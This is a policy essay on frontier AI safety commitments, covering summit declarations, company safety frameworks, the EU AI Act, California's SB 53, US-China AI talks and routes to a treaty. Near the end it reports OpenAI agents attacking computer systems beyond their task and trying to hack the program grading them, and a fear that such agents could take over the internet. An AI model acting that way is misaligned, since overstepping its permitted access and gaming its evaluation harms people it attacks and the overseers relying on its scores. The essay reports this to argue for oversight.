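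A year later the United States and the United Kingdom endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, as did China and Russia. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) put the total at 91 by 24 February. The declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) does not contain the word "safety", but it has a short passage on security in which governments recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

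Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, called it "another round of generic voluntary promises" (Free Malaysia Today, 2026). She argued that the American endorsement showed the industry was content with it.

Companies also made new promises in New Delhi, but on different subjects. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others promised to improve how they measure AI's use in the economy and how they test systems in different languages and cultures. TIME reported that these commitments did not overtly mention the earlier summits' work on risk. It also quoted Michael Kratsios, who was blunter in New Delhi than at the United Nations, as saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

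| Text | Who accepted it | Promise on severe risk | Threshold | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | G7 governments, on behalf of no company in particular | Developers should test for listed dangers | None | None |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Understand the risks and act "as appropriate" | None | None |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a framework; stop if risks stay too high | Each company sets its own | Paris summit |
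| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Work on shared thresholds | Left to later proposals | Paris summit (an ambition) |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | None | None | None |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | None | None | None |

Governments' promises became more precise for about six months and then much vaguer. Only two of the four governmental summit texts, Bletchley and New Delhi, were endorsed by both China and the United States, home to most of the leading developers. Neither text contains a threshold or a deadline. The Seoul ministers' plan was the closest governments had come to agreeing on a common danger level, but no later summit declaration took it up.

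### Who published a framework

The companies that made commitments at Seoul had a firmer deadline than the ministers, and anyone can easily check whether they published anything. The UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025. The total eventually reached twenty.

By December 2025 twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Ten of these were among the original sixteen. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices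 such as phones.

Ten months after the Paris deadline, two fifths of the signatories had not published a framework, the simplest of their commitments. Most of the best-known American developers had, which matters more for the risk. But three of the six companies that had published nothing are Chinese, and two other leading Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

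### What the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research group SaferAI, is the fullest study of the frameworks. It scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company has stated the most risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths from a biological attack. One researcher scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, and two others reviewed all the scores. Vague commitments using "may" scored lower than firm ones using "will".

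| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft, Amazon | 18% |
| xAI, NVIDIA | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

These scores look terrible, but they are measured against a demanding standard. Airlines and nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods, and Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as an aspiration. The ranking also depends on what one measures. AI Lab Watch, which looked at a wider range of company behaviour, gave Meta 5%, far below Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in their ranking.

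A company that copied the strongest existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median score of 18%. That score is a better guide to what is feasible. Companies can't plausibly argue that all the missing commitments are impractical when their competitors have already made many of them.

The low scores on thresholds matter most for the Seoul promise. According to the Seoul text, "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying what would count. Many wrote only that they "may consider" pausing. The median score was 6% on measures against losing control of a model, one of the two dangers the ministers described. The companies published frameworks on the required subject, but an outsider would often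 struggle to tell whether a company had breached its own thresholds.

### How the promises changed

Some of the frameworks have become weaker. In February 2025 xAI published a draft in which it committed to having outside testers try to defeat its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in the final version, published in August. xAI wrote instead that it "may" give vetted testers unredacted copies of its publications. It also dropped the draft's specific danger levels, which its Grok 4 model, released in July, had exceeded on cyberattack tests. xAI had not broken a rule in force, because the draft was not final.

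Google DeepMind loosened its threshold for models that could speed up AI research. Version 2.0 of its framework covered substantial acceleration and gave twice the pace of 2020 to 2024 as an example, while version 3.0 refers only to acceleration "from historical rates", with no number. The company also added a provision that lets it consider how much a release would add to the risk competitors have already created.

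The study found that neither company clearly explained these changes. That seems hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to explain changes in approach publicly. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may have learned that its first wording was a mistake, or may have changed its public text without changing what staff do. An explanation would have let outsiders tell such cases apart.

In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. It published long arguments for the change, so it followed the Seoul transparency rule while giving up one of the firmest promises any developer had made. METR's *Published company policies* lists four later versions, the last numbered 3.4. Anthropic had published only four versions in the policy's first two and a half years.

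Several frameworks allow a company to do less because of its rivals. Under an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model without them. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make an attack possible. Each rule is sensible for one company acting alone, since holding back achieves little if the danger already exists elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

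### What documents can show about conduct

A framework shows what a company promised, but it is harder to establish whether the company kept the promise. The public record can mislead, because a company may be careful but publish little, or publish an impressive policy and ignore it. Stelling and colleagues found one clear breach. xAI's framework committed it to sharing test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

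Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to measure conduct more directly. They studied eight commitments, on topics such as testing, security and reporting, that companies began making to the Biden administration in July 2023. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of sixteen companies had met them. A company scored zero on an indicator if the researchers found no adequate evidence from the company itself.

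The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024, a year after the first group. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, had the six highest scores.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them could run the model without any of its maker's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. These scores do not necessarily mean that security was poor. Some of the eleven mostly do not develop their own models, and a company with good security has reasons not to describe it in public. The companies had promised to protect their weights but had not promised to publish how they did it.

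Even a high score does not show that the promise changed anything, because OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without promising the White House it would. Wang and colleagues recommend that within, say, six months of making a commitment, companies publicly report what they did to meet it.

The Hiroshima code now has a reporting scheme of roughly this kind. The OECD launched it in February 2025 at the G7's request, and organisations use it to answer a standard set of questions about how they manage risk. The OECD published 19 responses at first, according to its *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page gives a total of 25 for the first round. The answers are self-reported. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* reports that the OECD stressed that a listing is neither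 an endorsement nor a certificate.

In May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the scheme that is easier for small firms to use (OECD, 2026). More than fifty organisations had pledged to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were not on the list, though they could still join. Anthropic and Google had pledged to take part in the first round. The scheme may spread good habits widely, but it is becoming less of a check on the few companies whose models could cause a catastrophe.

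None of this evidence shows what a company would do if keeping a promise meant a large sacrifice. Finding that out would require an outsider who can see the company's test results and internal decisions and has the power to act on them.

### From promises to statutes

The companies that made the White House commitments intended to follow them only until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The G7 asked developers to follow the Hiroshima code while governments worked on more lasting rules. The EU and California have since passed such rules.

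In the EU, the AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Act gave the European Commission power to impose fines from 2 August 2026. The postponement of July 2026 applied to the Act's separate duties for high-risk systems.

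The Act does not describe a safety framework, but the *Code of Practice*, whose final version dates from 10 July 2025, does. A developer can sign the code to show that it complies with the Act, and must then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. Signing is optional, and Meta refused in July 2025, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties.

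California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it if they have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The framework must cover models used only inside the company, which the Council of Europe's convention may not cover. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

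SB 53 is the clearest case so far of a frontier-risk commitment becoming legally binding. Most of the big American developers already had frameworks when it passed, and California made it a violation of state law to ignore them. The link between company commitments and law is less clear in the EU. Legislators there settled the duties for general-purpose models in December 2023, before the Seoul summit, so the Seoul promises cannot have caused them. But Anthropic had published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and the people who later wrote the EU's code of practice could draw on several companies' frameworks.

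Politicians in Washington have tried to stop states from making such rules. In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In an executive order that December, President Trump directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal SB 53 by itself, because overriding a state statute requires an act of Congress or a court ruling that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

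### One framework under three sets of rules

Suppose a large Californian developer has promised in a published framework that, if tests show a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, it will not release the model until outside experts confirm that the safeguards work. Tests then show that a new model would give such help. A rival releases a similar model the following week, and the company releases its own everywhere, including in the EU, without waiting for the experts.

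| | Seoul commitments | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework | Companies that signed | Developers that signed the code | Large frontier developers |
| Who sees it | The public | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | The public |
| Who sets the danger level | The company | The company, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny | The company |
| Who can act on a breach | Nobody | The European Commission | The state's attorney general |
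| Largest fine | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The company has broken its Seoul promise, and the only consequence is damage to its reputation. California's attorney general could sue, because SB 53 requires the company to comply with its own framework. The fine would be small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers. The European Commission could fine it far more and order it to restrict or withdraw the model in the EU.

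Suppose the company had rewritten its framework the day before the release to say that it "may consider" asking outside experts. The Seoul commitments would allow this if the company published its reasons. SB 53 has much the same rule, with thirty days to publish the new text and a justification, so the release might be legal in California. Under the EU's AI Act, the company would still have to reduce the model's systemic risks, whatever its framework said.

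California has made companies' promises binding without requiring them to promise much. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. The fine gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer a statement that the company may consider a pause over a firm rule against releasing a dangerous model, because the statement is almost impossible to violate.

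A company can also put its legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues graded the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. If a court treated only the compliance document as the framework that SB 53 requires, Anthropic could change or abandon the more ambitious commitments in its voluntary policy without risking a fine.

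## Whether frontier-risk commitments could become a treaty

An optimist who has watched AI principles give way to a treaty in Strasbourg can argue that frontier-risk commitments will go the same way. The argument runs:

1. Governments and companies share a vocabulary for the most severe risks from AI.
2. They have already made promises in that vocabulary.
3. Governments have a forum in which to turn the promises into law.
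4. The states that host the leading developers have an interest in binding one another.
5. So those states can agree on a treaty about frontier risk.

The first three premises roughly describe the Council of Europe's position when it began drafting, but the fourth is new. Norway would lose nothing by giving its bank customers a way to complain about an AI system, even if Japan did not do the same. But a state that slows its AI developers could lose a great deal if its rival does not slow its own.

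### Words without numbers

The United States and China now use much the same language about AI risk. In September 2026 President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They match almost word for word, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI".

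That difference is harmless if both sides mean the same technology. The bigger problem is that neither government has publicly defined "incident". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. It also cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

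The Council of Europe's negotiators settled their definition of AI only five months before the treaty's adoption, so negotiators of a frontier-risk treaty could also leave definitions until late. A danger threshold would be harder to postpone, because it determines who has to stop, and every government will work out which of its own companies a given number would affect.

### Promises that may replace a law

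AI companies are still making new safety commitments. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that the accord made self-regulation Washington's formal answer to a series of AI safety failures.

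A promise like this can delay a law as easily as prepare for one, and CAHAI feared such delay from voluntary codes in 2020. The signatories and the White House already disagree about which this accord will do. Basu reported that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the accord as the end of the job, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". There are some signs that it could lead to legislation. The text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. California has already shown that a legislature can make companies' own frameworks binding.

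These promises also differ from a treaty because companies made them, while treaties bind states. The United States can promise China that Anthropic will delay training a dangerous model only if American law lets the government enforce the delay. American negotiators raised the same difficulty in Strasbourg when they refused to commit Congress to regulating companies.

Many people inside the companies would welcome a law because they doubt that any company can slow down alone. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated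 AI development, but did not say whether anyone should use them.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's filing to sell shares to the public that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators unilaterally but would go further only if the whole industry did. He also reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research. A company in that position has a motive both to lobby for a common rule and to break it.

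### Three incomplete forums

The Council of Europe already has an AI convention and the experience of drafting it, but China could join only once the convention is in force, and only if every Party consented to inviting it. Ukraine, for example, could refuse if it had ratified by then. The convention's purpose is also limited, according to its explanatory report, to matters within the Council of Europe's mandate, so a rule on models that copy themselves, for instance, would need a link to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The right to life would probably provide that link, though it is an odd starting point for a rule about computer security.

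The United Nations includes nearly every state, but its work on AI has so far produced only soft law, and the United States rejects central control of AI by international bodies. The new dialogue between Washington and Beijing includes only the two states whose agreement matters most. Okolo and Raji describe the African Union's AI strategy as non-binding guidance that lays the foundation for a binding regional instrument, which would be another case of an organisation turning its own soft law into binding law. A deal between Washington and Beijing would do little for the African Union's members, even though a dangerous model could harm them too.

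Governments have negotiated treaties outside a standing forum before. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom negotiated the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests among themselves, then opened it to other states. The governments that host the leading AI companies could do the same if they wanted a treaty, so the third premise, the lack of a forum, matters less than it seems to.

### What a state loses if its rival cheats

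A simple game illustrates the case for states binding one another. Two states each choose whether to slow their AI development or race, and the table shows how good each outcome is for the state choosing. The numbers are invented, and only their order and rough size matter.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State slows | 3 | 1 |
| State races | 4 | 2 |

Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets 2. Both would prefer to slow together, which would give each 3. This is the optimist's fourth premise, and it gives each state a reason to accept limits in exchange for limits on the other.

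Suppose the two governments sign a treaty. If one cheats, the other finds out in time with probability *p* and starts racing too. Cheating is then worth 2*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 2*p*, which is less than the 3 from complying only if *p* is greater than one half. If a government valued a lead in AI at 10 instead of 4, cheating would be worth 10 − 8*p*, and the treaty would hold only if *p* were above seven eighths. The more decisive a government believes a lead would be, the more reliable verification must be for compliance to be in its interest.

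Verification doesn't help if a government thinks racing is safe. The 2 in the table then becomes a 3, and the government has nothing to gain from a treaty. The American president seems to hold roughly this view. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reported that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said that it must develop under human control. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

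Such beliefs can change quickly, and a serious accident might change them. The fourth premise is therefore best read as a conditional claim that states have an interest in binding one another if their leaders think an unchecked race is worse than a mutual slowdown.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 10 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models and to open a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the testing to take place before release. China's official account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), mentioned only an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not include testing.

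Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

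The Council of Europe's negotiators left national defence out of their convention altogether, yet the two main AI powers found something to agree on in this area. An exclusion that eased agreement in 2024 need not mean that states can never agree on the subject. But Bessent said the undertaking had "nothing to do with competition", and it does not require either country to give up a lead. He also did not describe any means of checking it or say what counts as a major operation.

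The United States has become stricter with China on matters that do affect the lead. In the same week, the Commerce Department further limited Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

China is more willing to talk about international institutions. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and Beijing generally wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. This falls well short of accepting limits on Chinese developers. Neither Beijing nor Washington appears to have proposed a treaty that would restrict how its own companies train models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

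### Old law and closed laboratories

The drafters of the Council of Europe convention could extend duties that states already had. Existing law covers frontier risk only in part. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 obliges its members, including the United States and China, to prevent anyone on their territory from developing biological weapons. A government could reasonably read this as a duty to stop a company from releasing a model that people could use to learn how to make them. No similar duty covers a model that escapes its operators' control, so a treaty would have to create one.

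The Biological Weapons Convention is also a discouraging precedent. It has no inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it while running a large secret weapons programme. In 2001 the United States rejected a protocol that would have added inspections, partly because inspectors might expose American companies' secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention is more encouraging. Its inspectors visit private chemical plants under rules that protect trade secrets, and both the United States and China accept these inspections.

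Inspectors at an AI company would have to judge what a model can do and how much of the company's research it is doing, whereas chemical inspectors know which substances they are looking for. Researchers have suggested that inspectors start with the chips used to train models. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that these chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later check whether a company had done a larger training run than the rules allowed.

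Checks on chips would catch a country that secretly trained a huge model, but they might miss progress that comes from faster research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's finding that growth in computing power does not explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If better ideas and AI assistance explain most of that acceleration, a treaty that measured only computing power would miss its main cause.

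Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as some bank supervisors work alongside bank staff. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies.

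Placing evaluators inside AI companies is a good method for a national regulator, but it is hard to imagine the United States admitting Chinese evaluators to OpenAI, or China admitting American evaluators to its own companies. The two might accept evaluators from a third country. Each might instead appoint its own evaluators and share only their conclusions, but then each government would have to trust the other's reports, and verification is supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

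The 1963 test ban got round this problem by prohibiting explosions in the atmosphere, which governments could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because governments could not agree on inspections. A first AI treaty might likewise cover very large training runs or public releases. Such a treaty would be worth having, though it would omit research inside laboratories, much as the convention does.

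### Five years at the new pace

The Council of Europe adopted its convention almost five years after the OECD adopted its principles. If negotiations on frontier risk began now and took as long, they would finish in late 2031.

By then the technology could have advanced much further than it did during the last negotiations. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. If that pace continued, five years would bring as much progress on such tasks as ten years at the earlier pace. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the tests, so five years could bring between 5.5 and 14.5 years' worth of progress at that pace. When METR included other companies' models, its estimate fell to 1.4 times the earlier pace, or seven years' worth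 of progress.

These figures come mostly from tasks with clear right answers, so they may be a poor guide to messier work. They also depend on the pace staying constant, but Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Amodei's own deadline is far shorter. A large group of OpenAI's agents had alarmed him by attacking computer systems unrelated to their task and trying to hack the program that was grading them. In September he worried that within six to twelve months a similar group with greater abilities could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines. He has an interest in the policy he was arguing for, and his forecast may well be wrong. But even if this took four times as long as he feared, a five-year negotiation would end too late.

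A treaty need not take five years, however. For part of the five years before the Framework Convention, the European Commission was waiting for its own AI Act, and the serious bargaining lasted about a year. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1963 test ban in under two weeks in July, and it was in force by October. They had been discussing a ban since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them the previous autumn. Governments can evidently write a treaty quickly once they want one and the technical work is done, which is a reason to do the technical work now, as the employees' letter asked.

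A treaty can go out of date even if it arrives in time. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which covers chemicals that damage the ozone layer, handles this in an unusual way. Its members can tighten existing limits by a qualified majority, and the change binds all of them without another ratification. An AI treaty with thresholds would need a similar procedure.

### Five routes

| Route | Who has to agree | Main difficulty |
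|---|---|---|
| Protocol to the Council of Europe convention | The Committee of Ministers, then each state that wants to be bound | China is outside, and the subject must fit a human rights treaty |
| Amendment of the convention | The Committee of Ministers, then every Party | One refusal blocks it |
| Separate framework convention | The states that negotiate it | Firm duties would probably come only in later protocols |
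| Small-group treaty | A few states with leading companies or chip factories | Other countries have no say |
| National laws first | Each legislature | Companies bound early may lose ground to those that are not |

A protocol to the convention looks like the easiest route to a treaty, at least in theory. The convention's preamble allows for one, and under Article 23(2)(b), the Conference of the Parties must consider supplementing or amending the text. The Conference cannot meet yet, but the Committee of Ministers does not have to wait for it before acting.

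A ban on human cloning, adopted before anyone had cloned a human being, is about the closest the Council of Europe has come to a rule on frontier risk. The Council opened its convention on biomedicine for signature in April 1997, weeks after the announcement of Dolly, the cloned sheep. In January 1998, before the convention was in force, it opened a protocol containing the ban. The protocol took effect in March 2001.

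The cloning protocol is an imperfect precedent because it could not bind Germany or Britain, where scientists had cloned Dolly. Neither country ever signed the biomedicine convention. When the United Nations tried to write a worldwide ban, governments disagreed about whether to include cloning for medical research, and in 2005 they settled for a non-binding declaration. A protocol on frontier AI could likewise impose firm duties only on states that have no frontier developers.

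An amendment under Article 28 is the least promising of the five options, because any Party could block it and it would still leave out China.

A separate framework convention could start with the right members. Governments agreed a general treaty on the ozone layer in 1985 and added the Montreal Protocol, which set firm limits, two years later. The protocol restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, so states that complied did not simply lose business to states that refused. Restricting trade in advanced chips could work the same way for AI, since few countries can make them. The United States would then have to offer China access to chips as a reward for restraint, which is close to the opposite of its current policy of withholding them to stay ahead.

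In the call for AI red lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including several Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used to do. They did not specify how governments should reach that agreement. Less than a month remains, and no such agreement appears close. The understanding on military decisions covers part of what they asked for, but it came from two leaders and has no published enforcement mechanism.

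*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is among the more demanding proposals. It is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, one tenth of the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Members would also track AI chips and prohibit some research outright. The draft is useful because it takes verification seriously and spells out what a strict treaty would involve, but it concedes that the political will does not exist.

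A treaty among a small group of countries would face fewer vetoes, but its members would be hard to choose. If China were left out, the treaty would bind the countries most worried about falling behind it. Including China would require inspections, which neither China nor the United States has offered.

### The 2026 plan for pacing AI

The remaining route, national laws first, has seen the most movement. Amodei's September essay set out three steps: evaluators inside companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. The steps need not come strictly in order. He noted that some forms of coordination among companies would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law, for example, generally disfavors agreements among rivals to slow down.

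In November he turned the first two steps into an outline for an American law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listed five principles:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test and audit them.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with people no longer in control of the process. Amodei suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.
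- Government would be able to pace the frontier, with power to block risky training.

He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. He also wants the United States to keep its export controls while it talks to China.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that a company designs for its own benefit. The September essay had also drawn criticism from the other political direction. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

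The charge of self-interest has some merit. A rule that holds everyone to the same pace preserves the leader's lead, and large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones. But the waiting period would first affect whichever company had the strongest model. Karpf's question also applies better to the White House accord than to the November plan, which would give the decision to government. A proposal can benefit its sponsor and still be right, so the practical test is whether the final law would bind Anthropic when it wanted to go faster.

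The plan would help the case for a treaty most by giving the United States something to offer. If the government could already make its companies wait, and had evaluators to confirm that they did, it could propose the same terms to Beijing. Until such a law passes, the United States could sign a frontier-risk treaty but would have no clear power to make its companies comply.

### What a trigger would need

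It is hard to persuade governments that doubt the danger of AI research to limit it permanently. They may more readily accept a trigger, meaning a limit that takes effect only if the danger appears. A trigger for AI research automation would need a measure of how much AI is speeding up the research, an assessor with access to the data, and a consequence fixed in advance. Anthropic in effect tested this approach in 2026, when it let METR check how close the company was to a threshold it had set itself for AI-accelerated progress.

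The measure immediately caused problems. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the report, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company put its central estimate just below two, considered it more likely too high than too low, and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

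This could happen without anyone being dishonest, because a threshold of two falls in the middle of METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9. The answer also depends on whether the rule counts all acceleration or only AI's contribution. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If the pace of progress has doubled and that share is right, then on a simple reading AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one, and a rule about AI's contribution would not yet apply. Negotiators would have to fix the tests, the baseline years and the formula beforehand, and companies could then adjust their models or their paperwork to suit them.

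METR spent eleven weeks on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and interviewed about fifteen employees, but it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems. The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Under an international treaty, some of those developers would be based in the states receiving the assessment. An assessor might be able to tell Beijing only whether an American company had crossed the line, and Chinese officials would have to trust that conclusion without seeing the evidence. METR did have the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and a treaty should give assessors at least the same right.

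The consequence is the part of these commitments most often missing. The channel between Washington and Beijing has no public threshold and no agreed response. Amodei's waiting period would be a proper consequence because it is specific and has an end date, so a government could tell its companies what they would be accepting.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in an amended share-offering document that it had met its threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and said it had not observed the necessary acceleration from current models. Its policy allowed this because either observed or expected acceleration was enough.

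Counting expectations makes sense because by the time anyone can measure a large acceleration, the faster research is already under way, and a rule that waits for proof may apply too late to do any good. But an outsider cannot check a forecast the way METR could check a test score. A company might forecast rapid progress to impress investors or to win support for rules that would slow its rivals, and a company that wanted to avoid a waiting period could forecast slower progress. The problem is worse between states. China would have little reason to accept an American forecast about a Chinese laboratory, and the United States would not halt its leading company because Beijing expected that company to make a breakthrough.

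A treaty could attach different consequences to expected and measured acceleration. Expected acceleration might bring duties that are easy to carry out and reverse, such as admitting evaluators and notifying other governments, while only measured acceleration would trigger a compulsory wait. A mistaken forecast would then do little damage. The remaining weakness is that governments relying on assessments like METR's review of the July models, which appeared in November, would learn that the line had been crossed months after it happened.
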